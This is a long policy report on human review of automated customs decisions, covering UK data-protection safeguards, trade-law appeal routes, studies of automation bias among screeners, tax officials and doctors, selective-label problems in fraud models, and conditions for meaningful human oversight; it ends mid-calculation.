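The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, is more specific in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). According to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should have the training and authority to change the decision, and must get involved before it takes effect. Designing the system or doing occasional spot checks doesn't count. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a manager who clicks to reject a job applicant because of a low automated score. A customs officer who clicks to detain every container that scores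 above 80 is in much the same position.

When the safeguards apply, the organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain "human intervention" and contest it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human intervention, which happens after a decision when the person asks for it, from human involvement, which happens before. The reviewer should have the original data, consider any new evidence and be able to change the decision. This is close to making the decision again, but it may not be quick, because the organisation has a month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex.

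The government considered the old rules too complex and wanted to encourage innovation while keeping robust safeguards, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in evidence to Parliament that people would lose the right to meaningful human involvement in most significant decisions about them. In customs they would lose less, because the old rules already allowed fully automated decisions that a law authorised. A British sole trader may be better off than one in Rotterdam, because the Act's safeguards also cover those decisions.

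Companies do not have these safeguards, because the Act protects only a "data subject", meaning a living individual. If the lamps went to a limited company in Felixstowe, the company could not use the Act to demand a human review of its duty bill. A sole trader probably could, since the ICO counts tax liabilities and penalties as legal effects. But the ICO also thinks that software makes no decision when it only applies a simple rule set by a person. So the safeguards might not cover a rule that stops every first-time importer, though they would probably cover a risk score based on the trader's record.

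Under the Act's separate provisions for law enforcement, an authority can withhold the safeguards if, for example, they would prejudice a criminal investigation. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect gets a human review without asking for one, which makes sense because people can't challenge a decision they don't know about. Customs could do the same for importers when it has to keep the reasons for a hold secret.

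### The routes that importers already have

A company has to use customs law instead. Two treaties between members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) require countries to provide appeals: the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and the newer Trade Facilitation Agreement. Only governments can bring disputes at the WTO, so importers depend on national procedures.

| Route | Who reviews | Independent of the first decision? | Does the importer get the goods or money meanwhile? | Can the importer challenge a bare flag? |
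|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Facilitation Agreement, Article 4 | A customs or other authority, a court, or both | An authority must be either independent or higher up | The article does not require it | Probably not |
| GATT, Article X:3(b) | A court, arbitrator or administrative body | Yes, with an exception for some older systems | The article does not require it | Unclear |
| US protest | Customs | Only partly; the importer can sometimes get a different officer | Goods often yes in duty disputes, no if excluded; duty no | No |
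| US Court of International Trade | A judge | Yes | Usually not before the court rules | No |
| EU customs appeal | Customs or another body first, then a higher body, which may be a court | Yes, at the second stage | Only if customs suspends the decision | Probably not |

Article 4 gives the right of appeal to "any person", so it protects companies too. The International Trade Centre's *Technical note on the WTO Trade Facilitation Agreement* reproduces the article's definition of a decision, which must have a legal effect on the rights and obligations of a specific person. A risk score alone would probably not qualify. The definition also covers a failure to act, where national law provides for this, so it could help an importer whose goods are stuck because customs has not made a decision. Customs must give reasons for its decisions, but the article does not require the reviewer to be human.

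The GATT requires "prompt review and correction" of administrative action on customs matters, which can include decisions that are not yet final. In a dispute between the Philippines and Thailand, Thai customs had demanded guarantees from cigarette importers to cover duty they might owe, and the importers could not promptly appeal against those demands. The WTO's Appellate Body found that this broke the rule. *Comment on Thailand–Cigarettes (Philippines)* examines the distinction the Appellate Body seemed to draw between final and provisional decisions. A government could argue that a long hold also needs prompt review, since it costs the importer money. The argument would be weaker for a score that has not yet delayed anything.

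In the United States, the deadlines depend on what the importer is challenging. An importer has 180 days to protest a duty bill, and customs has up to two years to answer. If the importer asks for a faster decision and customs doesn't answer within 30 days, the protest counts as refused. The importer then has 180 days to sue, but must pay the bill first. If the court finds that the importer paid too much, customs refunds the excess with interest.

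The deadlines for detained goods are shorter. Once the goods count as excluded under the 30-day rule, the importer can protest. *Exclusions Seized are not Excluded from Court* (2011), a post on a customs law blog, explains that the importer can sue if customs does not answer the protest within another 30 days. So if customs never formally refuses the goods, the importer must wait about 60 days to reach a judge. The court can order customs to release the goods unless customs shows a good reason for the delay.

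If customs doesn't answer a protest, American law treats it as refused, which at least lets the importer go to court. The Trade Facilitation Agreement also allows countries to treat an unanswered appeal as decided in the trader's favor. That would be much closer to what supporters of quick review want, because customs would lose any case it ignored. But customs would also have to release some illegal goods whenever it fell behind.

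Even the American deadlines may not produce a quick answer. In the case where customs gave "further analysis needed" as its reason, it detained a chemical in November 2023. The importer protested in December, but customs rejected the protest, saying there was no decision that could be protested. When customs seized the chemical in September 2024, the U.S. Court of International Trade was still hearing arguments about whether it could take the case. It eventually ruled that it could. The court said the government's approach would leave importers with "no way of knowing" whether they could protest.

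A successful challenge may also leave the original flag unreviewed. In *Inspired Ventures, LLC v. United States*, Judge Lisa Wang (2024) describes two shipments of Chinese tyres that customs put on hold in November 2023. Customs suspected tariff evasion because the importer was new and the tyres faced extra duties. The opinion does not say whether software chose the shipments. Officers examined the tyres about a week later and detained them over a possible breach of safety rules. The court case concerned only that detention, so customs did not have to justify its original suspicion. Eleven months after the tyres arrived, Wang had ruled only that the court could hear the case.

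If customs seizes goods within the first 30 days, the importer may have to start again in a different court. In a case about a German machine for processing cannabis, Judge Katzmann ruled that because customs had seized the machine within that period, the law did not treat it as excluded, and the importer had to challenge the seizure in a federal district court.

The EU's old customs code, which still applies for now, lets anyone appeal a customs decision that directly and individually concerns them. Member states set the deadlines. An appeal does not normally suspend the decision, but customs must suspend it if there is good reason to think it breaks customs law or could cause irreparable damage. If the dispute is about duty, the importer usually has to provide a guarantee. The lamp company in Rotterdam could argue that missing the holiday season would cause irreparable damage, but customs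 might reply that lost sales are only a financial loss.

### What a challenge needs

Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, look to Australian administrative law for features that automated systems could copy. They chose the features informally, drawing on Lyons's experience in government, so the list is a starting point and not a tested standard. For the lamp importer, a working system would need:

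- **A right to challenge.** The rules must say which decisions are open to review and who can ask for it.
- **A fair hearing.** Customs should warn the importer of a likely adverse decision and allow a response.
- **Notice.** The importer must learn that customs has made a decision and how to start a review.
- **Reasons.** Customs should state the facts it found, the evidence for them and why they led to this decision.
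- **A route to review.** This could start with another customs officer and continue to an outside tribunal or a court.
- **A reviewer who can consider the whole dispute.** A "merits review" asks whether the decision was right, but a judicial review in Australia asks only whether the authority made it lawfully.
- **A remedy.** Someone must be able to release the lamps, correct the bill or order customs to decide again.

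Review on request needs to cover the merits of the decision, because a court that checks only the procedure could find that customs followed every step and leave the wrong country of origin in place. Lyons and colleagues also ask whether a second algorithm would repeat the first one's decision. It might if customs gave it the same trade data, so the importer's new evidence has to go to a person who can assess it.

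Lyons and colleagues report that submissions to the Australian consultation also say a challenge must be affordable and easy to start. Some suggest allowing class actions or letting other groups bring a case on someone's behalf. A trade association could then challenge one faulty rule for fifty small importers, none of which could justify hiring its own lawyer.

### A thousand wrong holds

Suppose customs software wrongly holds 1,000 containers in a year, and importers can ask for a human review of any hold. They challenge 5% of these holds, or 50, and reviewers reverse 80% of those, or 40. The other 960 mistakes stand because importers didn't challenge 950 of them and reviewers wrongly upheld 10.

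Better reviewers would hardly change this. Even if they never made a mistake, they would correct 50 wrong holds and 950 would still stand. Getting more importers to challenge their holds would help much more. If importers challenged half of the wrong holds and the reversal rate stayed the same, reviewers would correct 400.

The reversal rate would not tell customs how many mistakes it had missed. Two ports could have the same 50 challenges and 40 reversals but very different software:

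| | Port A | Port B |
|---|---|---|
| All holds | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong holds | 1,000 | 100 |
| Challenges to wrong holds | 50 | 40 |
| Challenges to correct holds | 0 | 10 |
| Reversals | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong holds that stand | 960 | 60 |

Port A's software makes ten times as many mistakes as Port B's, and Port A's reviewers miss some of them, while Port B's reviewers get every case right. Both ports would still report a reversal rate of 80%. The ICO sensibly advises organisations to look for faults in the software when reviewers often reverse its decisions. But a low reversal rate would not show that the software works well, because the importers with the best cases might not have challenged its decisions.

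Cost is one reason they might not. Ignoring any wider benefits, a challenge makes financial sense only if

*p × V > C*

where *p* is the chance of winning, *V* is what the importer would gain and *C* is the cost of the challenge. Suppose customs has overcharged the lamp company by $3,000, a lawyer costs $4,000 and the chance of winning is 80%. The expected gain is $2,400, so the company should pay the wrong bill. It should do so even if it is certain to win, unless it can recover the lawyer's fee. A larger importer with the same problem in fifty containers has an expected gain of $120,000, and should challenge. The mistakes that stand will therefore tend to fall on small firms.

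Other people may not know how to challenge a decision, or may expect to be ignored. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 social media users by Sarah Myers West, in which 230 had appealed against the removal of their posts and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who didn't appeal said they didn't know how or expected no reply. An appeal against a removed post is usually free, so cost can't explain this. Importers have more money at stake and often have a broker to advise them, so they may challenge more often, but the 5% in the example is only an assumption.

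Delay reduces *V* further. If customs holds a container of cherries with three weeks of shelf life, the fruit will rot long before the importer can reach an American court. The importer may not even have that route, because the 30-day rule does not apply when the law lets another agency decide whether goods may enter, as it often does for food. The Trade Facilitation Agreement tells countries to give perishable goods priority in examinations, but a faster examination does not give the importer a way to contest the decision.

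Even though lamps don't spoil, a small firm that borrowed money to buy them may lose its main customer if it misses the holiday season, and winning the challenge won't bring that customer back. Firms that expect this may sell the goods elsewhere or abandon them instead of challenging the decision, so their cases aren't included in the reversal rate.

Supporters of review on request can partly answer this objection by proposing that customs use successful challenges to find and correct similar mistakes. Suppose 30 of the 40 reversals involve a rule that treats new Chinese-owned factories as suspect, and the same rule caused 600 of the 1,000 wrong holds. If customs reopened and corrected all 600, only 390 mistakes would remain after the other 10 reversals. But customs would have to look for the pattern and reopen cases that nobody had challenged. The accounting firm KPMG's Future AI Forum made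 a similar point in the Australian consultation, arguing that the burden of contesting decisions shouldn't fall only on victims.

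## Do reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Review helps an importer only if the reviewer can tell a wrong output from a right one. This is true whether reviewers check every adverse decision or only contested ones. Customs software can flag goods that comply with the rules or pass goods that break them, and a reviewer may be good at catching one kind of mistake and bad at catching the other.

There seems to be no published trial comparing customs officers with and without a tariff-code or fraud tool. The closest is the Madagascar trial, in which advice about risky declarations hardly raised revenue, but bribery could explain that result just as well as poor judgement. The best evidence on accuracy comes from studies of people whose work is similar, namely airport staff who look for bombs in X-ray images and tax officials in Senegal.

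### Screeners who see an alarm

At some airports, software draws a red frame around anything in an X-ray image that might be an explosive, much as the Lithuanian system does with trucks and railway wagons. A screener then decides whether someone should search the bag. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) analysed the results of 98 professional screeners who did this in a simulator. The bombs were inside laptops and other electronic devices, which hid the wires and detonators that screeners learn to recognise. Screeners had up to 15 seconds per image.

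The experiment randomly assigned screeners to three groups. The first saw the devices in separate trays, without software. The second saw the same trays with the software's red frames. The third also had the software, but the devices were inside packed bags, which made the bombs harder to see. Each screener judged 384 images, 16 of which contained a bomb. The software framed 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 harmless images, so about a quarter of its alarms on these images were right. The screeners knew how often the software made mistakes and had practised with it.

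The table applies the average rates that Huegli and colleagues report to those numbers.

| | Software alone | Screener, device in tray | Screener, device in bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framed bombs stopped, out of 12 | 12 | 7.0 (58%) | 5.5 (46%) |
| Unframed bombs stopped, out of 4 | 0 | 1.6 (40%) | 0.7 (18%) |
| All bombs stopped, out of 16 | 12 | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Framed harmless images stopped, out of 34 | 34 | 4.4 (13%) | 2.7 (8%) |

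The screeners caught some of the bombs that the software missed, but they dismissed many more of its correct alarms, so the screeners and software together found fewer bombs than the software alone. Screeners who saw trays did find more bombs with the software than without it.

The screeners did help the owners of harmless bags by dismissing about nine in ten false alarms, but they also raised new ones. In the tray group, they marked 9% of the roughly 300 harmless images without a frame as suspect. That added about 27 false alarms, which cancelled most of the benefit. In the bag group the rate was only 3%, so the owners of harmless bags gained a lot, but anyone carrying a bomb would also have been more likely to get through.

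Two opposite habits produced these results. Screeners who see many false alarms start to ignore true ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. When the software raises no alarm, they tend to assume that the bag is safe, which is automation bias. The same people did both, and more often when the bombs were harder to see. Training reviewers to distrust software could therefore reduce automation bias but worsen the cry-wolf effect.

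The cry-wolf effect depends on how often the alarms are right. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which 122 screeners used software of varying quality. When only 30% of the software's alarms were right and it raised false alarms on 20% of harmless images, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets. About 30% of the alarms from the imaginary false-origin tool for Vietnamese shipments were also right. If customs officers reacted to it as the screeners did, they would clear about 200 of the 400 shipments it had correctly flagged.

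A later experiment, reported in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), had more encouraging results. It analysed the results of 99 screeners. The software again framed 75% of the bombs, but the screeners found between 90% and 93%, depending on the group. Even if they accepted every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs that the software missed. The bombs in this experiment had parts that trained staff can recognise, and 60% of the alarms were right, compared with about a quarter in the 2022 experiment. Either difference could explain the better result.

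In some images in the 2025 experiment, the software also framed something harmless as a possible bomb while a real knife lay elsewhere in the bag. Screeners who had to deal with these false alarms had a miss rate for knives about 8 percentage points higher. Similarly, if software flagged the lamps' low price, an officer might spend an hour on the invoices and not notice that the declared origin was false.

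These results should apply fairly well to customs analysts who read container scans under time pressure. But bombs and weapons were much more common in the experiments than at real airports, and rare targets are easier to miss. Huegli and colleagues expect the harm from misplaced alarms to be greater in real work. They recommend that staff physically search every bag that triggers an alarm, so that nobody can dismiss an alarm just by looking at a screen. Customs could do that with containers only if the software raised few false alarms, because opening a container costs far more than opening a bag.

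The results apply less well to tariff codes and origin, because an officer can't tell from a declaration where goods were made, whereas a screener can sometimes see the detonator. If reviewers do best when they can check the answer themselves, an officer with only trade data is in the same position as the screeners who looked for a bomb hidden in a packed bag.

### Tax inspectors and a risk score

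Tax inspectors did much better than software at choosing which firms to audit in a large trial in Senegal. Inspectors chose half of the firms in the annual audit programme, and software chose the other half using a risk score. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the audits chosen by software were 17 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 47% less evasion than those chosen by inspectors. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

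Another version of the abstract of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* gives 89% instead of 47%. The 47% figure is probably the one to use, because *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) repeats it. In a World Bank review of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reran the code and reproduced every result in the main part of the paper. That rules out most computing mistakes, but it doesn't test whether the study was well designed.

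An early account of the trial, *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), explains how the score worked. The researchers combined firms' tax returns with customs records, government payments and information from the firms' trading partners. They looked for contradictions, such as sales declared below what customs records implied, and anomalies, such as a profit margin far below those of similar firms. The score gave more weight to contradictions, because an odd profit margin may only mean that a firm is badly run. It added up the points over four years.

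The researchers chose a simple formula that inspectors could understand. They had also tried a machine-learning model, which predicted past evasion about as well. The final paper concludes that machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately, so the formula's simplicity probably doesn't fully explain the weak result.

Part of the gap may have arisen because inspectors chose not to conduct some of the audits selected by the score. They knew which cases they had not picked, and they received no extra pay for working on them. But even among the audits that inspectors started, those selected by the score were about five percentage points less likely to reveal evasion, according to early results based on partial data. Inspectors had picked firms with about 53% more declared turnover, and larger firms usually have more tax to recover.

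In the early results, the score was more likely than the inspectors to pick firms that turned out to be evading tax when there were data from outside the firm, such as customs records or government payments, and less likely when there were none. Outside data were available for only about 28% of taxpayers. This matters especially for trade because the declaration customs has for every shipment is the importer's own account. Outside data would be foreign export records or the factory's accounts, and customs often has neither.

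The trial also tested giving inspectors information similar to a flag. For some desk audits, which inspectors do from their offices, the researchers supplied either the main risks that the score had identified or a readable file of the combined data. Inspectors started more of these audits but did not find significantly more evasion. As in Madagascar, telling officials where to look affected their actions more than the amounts they recovered.

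### Property values in Dakar

The Senegalese tax administration got the opposite result when it valued property. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) studied a property tax census of more than 41,600 properties in Dakar. In 47 randomly chosen neighbourhoods, officials estimated each property's value on the spot. In another 47, a formula calculated the value from satellite images and details officials had recorded, such as features of the building. Certified assessors then valued 2,289 of the properties as a benchmark.

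The formula's values were 45% closer to the benchmark than the officials' values. A second formula, which used no information from officials, was 56% closer. It had looked weaker when the researchers built it, but it did better in practice because officials had entered wrong details about the buildings, which distorted the first formula's results. An officer who enters information into a tariff tool can distort its results in the same way. If the officer enters the wrong figure for how much of the lamp's cost comes from the loudspeaker, every later step will be wrong.

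The officials also differed from one another, and these differences explained 34% of the variation in their valuation errors. The officials tended to greatly undervalue expensive properties, so the effective tax rate was 3.8% on the cheapest fifth of properties and 1.7% on the most expensive fifth, although the tax code implied a higher rate for expensive properties.

Bribery could have caused this, so the researchers showed officials photographs of properties in a test where the officials had nothing to gain. They made the same mistakes, which suggests that they didn't know what expensive properties were worth. They also valued the same property 31% lower when its owner was described as retired. Knebelmann and colleagues found that more training or stricter selection of officials would not help much.

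Officials were still less likely than the formula to overvalue the cheapest properties, and they did better when they met the owner or when the property was rented. Knebelmann and colleagues therefore suggest that a government worried about overcharging poor owners should let officials value the cheapest fifth and use the formula for the rest. For customs, this supports letting software estimate ordinary prices and having an officer listen to importers with unusual ones, such as a real discount from a factory on last year's lamps.

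Knebelmann and colleagues explain the difference from the audit trial in two ways. The inspectors in that trial were highly skilled, whereas the field officials knew little about property prices. The property formulas were also based on 4,916 professional valuations, but nobody had a comparable record of which firms had evaded tax. Software did better than people when it had plenty of correct answers to learn from, but worse when people knew things that the data left out. Customs probably has good answers for common tariff codes but few for origin, because each one may require a factory visit.

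Research on Italian sole proprietors complicates this explanation, because a model there did well without a set of independent answers. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used past audits, which officials had selected. They estimate that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with ones chosen by their algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. But they calculated this from old records, and no Italian inspector had to carry out the algorithm's choices, so reluctance like that of Senegal's inspectors could not affect the result.

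### Biased and mistaken advice

An official may also accept an unfair recommendation. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a report on an experiment with 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender, but their own prejudices still had some effect.

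In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the advice. A customs officer might similarly put revenue first when a tool treats Chinese ownership as suspicious. But the officer could have a factory's records to test the suspicion against, whereas a recruiter can't check how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

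*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three earlier experiments in the Netherlands, in which people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than advice from a human expert. The experiments had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and those in the third were civil servants. The result seems at first to contradict the idea of automation bias, but it doesn't mean that participants were good at spotting bad advice. People may trust algorithms and human experts too much, and to the same degree. In that case, a second officer's opinion could mislead a reviewer as easily as a risk score.

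In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whatever its source. The civil servants did not do this. They took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused many parents of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more careful. If so, awareness of a recent failure can improve review, though the experiment can't show how long the effect lasts.

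Language models add another difficulty because they give fluent arguments for wrong answers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, even though all 44 had taken a course on using AI and could consult other sources. The sample is small and medicine differs from customs, but a broker who checks a chatbot's tariff code does a similar job. However, the broker has the legal notes, which can settle many questions about codes more firmly than a textbook can settle a diagnosis.

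Before these newer experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 studies from 2020 to 2023 in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The average is now mostly of historical interest, because current AI systems are much more capable than those in the studies. The pattern still fits the Dakar valuations, where the officials' input made the formula worse.

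An officer who improves the results of a weak origin tool may make a better tool's results less accurate, unless the officer has evidence that the tool lacks. This is a reason to be careful about improving the software while keeping the same reviewer.

Few authorities publish how often reviewers override a system in daily use. Poland's employment service is an exception. Its advisers changed the category the algorithm had chosen for a job seeker in only 0.58% of cases. Given the advisers' workload and the pressure from some managers, it is hard to believe that the algorithm was right in nearly all the others. But finding out how many job seekers the advisers should have moved to another category would require assessing them independently.

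### Fraud without a verdict

The airport researchers knew which images contained a bomb because they had put it there. Customs normally has to inspect a shipment to learn whether its declaration is true, so a false declaration on an uninspected shipment looks the same in the records as an honest one. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the verdict used to train a model.

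Most declarations are never inspected, so they have no verdict. In *GraphFC*, Singh, Tsai and colleagues (2023) reproduce figures for 90 countries, of which about 40% physically inspect fewer than 5% of declarations and about 72% inspect fewer than 30%. To test how much the missing verdicts matter, they took about two million declarations from a country that had a verdict for each one, hid some of the verdicts and trained fraud models on the rest. The models did reasonably well when they had verdicts for more than 30% of the declarations, and much worse below that.

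Real customs data are probably worse than this test suggests. Singh and colleagues chose at random which verdicts to keep, so those verdicts still represented all the goods, whereas customs officers inspect goods that look suspicious. If officers have spent years opening containers from Vietnam and hardly any from Malaysia, their records will contain many Vietnamese frauds and few Malaysian ones, even when traders cheat equally often in both countries.

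If designers train a new model on those records and count uninspected goods as honest, it will learn that Malaysian goods are safe. If they leave those goods out, it will have too few Malaysian cases to learn much. Either way, it will probably send officers back to the Vietnamese containers, where finding more fraud will seem to confirm that the model was right. Inspectors can also corrupt the records directly by taking bribes to report clean inspections.

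GraphFC, Singh and colleagues' model, reduces the problem by also learning from declarations without verdicts. It links declarations that share an importer or a tariff code. If customs has caught an importer undervaluing lamps, the model can use that when it scores the importer's other shipments, including those under codes that officers rarely check. It first learns the general structure of all declarations, then uses the available verdicts to predict the chance of fraud and the extra revenue.

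In tests on data from three countries, GraphFC increased the share of frauds found by up to 252% compared with the best earlier model. This is a relative increase, so a rise from 10% to about 35% would be one example. The research covers only undervaluation. Links can also spread mistakes as well as discoveries. If customs wrongly penalised the lamp importer once, the model might treat all its later shipments as more suspicious. Links also can't reveal a kind of fraud that officers have never found anywhere.

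Missing verdicts also hide the reviewer's mistakes. Customs finds out whether a flag was right only if the Lithuanian analyst sends the wagon for inspection; if the analyst dismisses the flag, the wagon leaves. Analysts therefore see every false alarm they sent for inspection but none of the smuggling they let through. This could strengthen the cry-wolf effect, because nearly everything they learn from experience suggests that the software flags too many wagons.

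### Random inspections

The simplest remedy is to inspect some goods at random, including goods the software has not flagged. In every 10,000 shipments, the false-origin tool flags 400 of the 500 with false origins, along with 950 honest ones. If customs investigates only flagged shipments, it finds the 400 frauds but never learns about the other 100, and its records would look the same if the tool had missed 1,000.

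Now suppose that customs also investigates 865 of the 8,650 unflagged shipments, chosen at random. It should find about 10 with a false origin. Since it checked a tenth of them, it can estimate that the tool missed about 100 in total. Because of chance, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 180, but customs could rule out a number as high as 1,000.

Random selection means that about 855 honest importers have to answer questions. Customs can reduce the harm by releasing their goods first and checking the production records afterwards. This works for checks on origin and value, but not for drugs or unsafe wiring. Customs should also tell importers that it chose them at random, so that honest companies don't worry that they did something wrong.

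Random selection is already normal in tax audits. Britain chose about 10% of its audits at random and Lesotho chose all of them, according to figures published in 2011 and cited by Bachas and colleagues. In the Senegal trial, the researchers also chose a small share of desk audits at random. Those firms were fairly typical of all registered firms, while the firms selected by the inspectors or by the score were larger than average.

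Random checks use up inspections that could have gone to more suspicious goods. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2022) studied this trade-off by simulating several years of inspections with real import data from three countries. "Active learning" means choosing which cases to check partly for what they will add to the model's training. One strategy always inspected the shipments rated most likely to be fraudulent, and another also inspected some whose predictions were uncertain. The mixed strategy eventually did better, because the goods and the ways of cheating changed, and inspecting only for familiar fraud did not keep the model up to date.

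Random inspection can catch errors that inspecting uncertain cases misses. If a model wrongly assigns Malaysian lamps a very low probability of fraud, it won't list them as uncertain, but a random draw can still select them. Customs might therefore devote most of the inspections it sets aside for learning to uncertain cases, which improve the model faster, and keep a smaller random sample to measure what the model misses.

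Battaglini and colleagues designed their Italian method to work without random audits, and it could suit a customs service that can't spare inspectors for them. But such methods rely on assumptions about the cases nobody checked, and the only way to test those assumptions is to check some of those cases.

To test its reviewers as well as its software, customs would have to draw a second random sample, from the flags that officers had dismissed. Suppose officers dismiss 500 of the tool's 1,350 flags, customs checks 50 of those at random, and 20 turn out to have a false origin. That would suggest that officers had wrongly cleared about 200 shipments, which would fit the experiments on the cry-wolf effect. If only one of the 50 were false, officers would probably be clearing mostly honest importers. The check works best if officers don't know in advance which dismissals customs will examine,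 because they could otherwise take more care over those files.

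## How to tell real review from a rubber stamp

An officer's signature on a detention looks the same whether the officer spent an hour on the file or a second. To tell the difference, a customs authority can examine its reviewers' working conditions and measure how much the reviewers improve on the software's output. Working conditions can show that meaningful review was impossible, but they can't prove that it happened.

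Suppose customs handles 100,000 shipments in a day, 1,000 of them illicit. Software flags for detention 700 of the illicit shipments and 4,950 of the lawful ones, including the lamps from Vietnam. Of these 5,650 flags, 12.4% are correct. Ten officers have seven hours each to confirm or reject them.

### Six conditions at a customs desk

In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor turned its analysis of mistaken assumptions into a list of about 40 practical measures, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. EU institutions can use it to assess themselves, but it is not a test of legal compliance, and it concerns decisions about individuals. National customs authorities don't have to follow it, though most of it would still make sense for customs work.

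The first condition is that the officer has the authority to release the lamps, not just to refer the flag to a supervisor. The EDPS recommends stating in the task description that operators may override the system. It also recommends "stop-the-line" authority, the power to halt the whole system if an operator suspects a general fault. Suppose a data error has listed every factory in one Vietnamese province as Chinese. If officers could only correct flags one at a time, hundreds of importers would wait. A port that stops its targeting software must still decide what to do with the containers. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's audit toolkit, suggests a fallback, such as switching to manual checks.

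Competence means the officer could work out the lamps' tariff code or origin without the software. The EDPS recommends testing operators without the system from time to time. This would show whether officers who have confirmed thousands of proposed codes can still find one themselves. Training should include cases where the system failed, and customs should review the training after every update because the new version may make different mistakes. Skills also differ between tasks, so a good X-ray analyst may be a poor judge of origin.

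The officers in the example have about 45 seconds per flag. That may be enough to spot a typing error, but not to study a factory's parts list. The EDPS recommends capping the workload for each shift and giving reviewers no other tasks during review. If a proper review takes ten minutes, an officer can do 42 in a seven-hour shift, so customs would need about 135 officers to review every flag. Customs could also raise the threshold so that the software produces fewer flags, but would then miss more illicit shipments.

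Reviewers also need information that the software lacked or misunderstood. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the example of an algorithm that mistakes a high amount for fraud when someone has only misplaced a comma. A person would quickly spot the mistake. If the factory writes the price of a lamp as 12,50 dollars, with a comma as the decimal mark, a program might read it as 1,250.

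Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says reviewers may sometimes need to ask the person concerned about an odd or missing entry, though it warns that such questions can be a burden. For customs, this would mean letting officers write to the importer instead of just rereading the data the software used. The Dutch government announced the final guidelines in Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

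A decision can also be unlawful because the reviewer had too little information. Canadian visa officers use Chinook, a tool that condenses applications into a spreadsheet. If such a tool shows an officer only part of an application, the decision may be unreasonable, according to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*.

The EDPS also wants reviewers to see the reasons for an output in plain language, along with a confidence score. A reason helps most when the officer can check it. An officer can check "price 100 times the average for this code" against the invoice, but has nothing to look up for "high risk, 87%". The EDPS noted in its earlier analysis that even a clear reason can mislead, citing an experiment in which simple explanations of wrong advice led clinicians to choose worse treatments.

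An independent officer forms their own view of the goods rather than just looking for reasons to agree with the software's flag. For decisions with legal or other serious effects, the EDPS recommends that more than one person review the case independently. It also recommends a set procedure for resolving disagreements, including those between a person and a high-confidence output from the system. An officer who reports to the person who bought the tool may be reluctant to reject its flags, and the ICO wants the organisation's reporting lines to reflect reviewers' independence.

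The last condition is that reviewers are not penalized for overriding the system. An officer who releases a container of counterfeit lamps may have to explain it to a superior, while one who detains a lawful container may never hear about it again. The EDPS recommends protecting operators from reprisals when they stop a system.

Paperwork can also discourage overrides. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, warns that if reviewers need more justification to disagree than to agree, an advisory tool can end up making the decisions. At 45 seconds per flag, a two-minute form for each override would take as long as reviewing almost three more flags. The "comply or explain" rule in the EU's customs code could have a similar effect. Customs could avoid this by requiring equally short reasons for confirming and rejecting flags.

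An authority may not know whether a person reviews the cases its automated tools select. *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), a letter from the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, to the state secretary for tax and customs, concerns such tools at the tax administration, which had more than 100. For some, there was no human intervention, or the administration didn't know whether there was any. For more than half of all the tools, the selection criteria rested on general experience or had no documented basis. The regulator asked for a plan to check all the tools against its requirements, including that selecting someone as a risk must not significantly affect them until a person has meaningfully intervened.

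### What a reviewer adds

Suppose the officers uphold 90% of the correct flags and 40% of the wrong ones. They then detain 630 illicit shipments and 1,980 lawful ones, so 24.1% of detentions are correct, compared with 12.4% of flags.

The improvement is easier to calculate with odds, the number of correct flags for each wrong one. Before review, the odds are 700 to 4,950, or about 0.141. Review multiplies the first number by 0.9 and the second by 0.4, which gives this rule:

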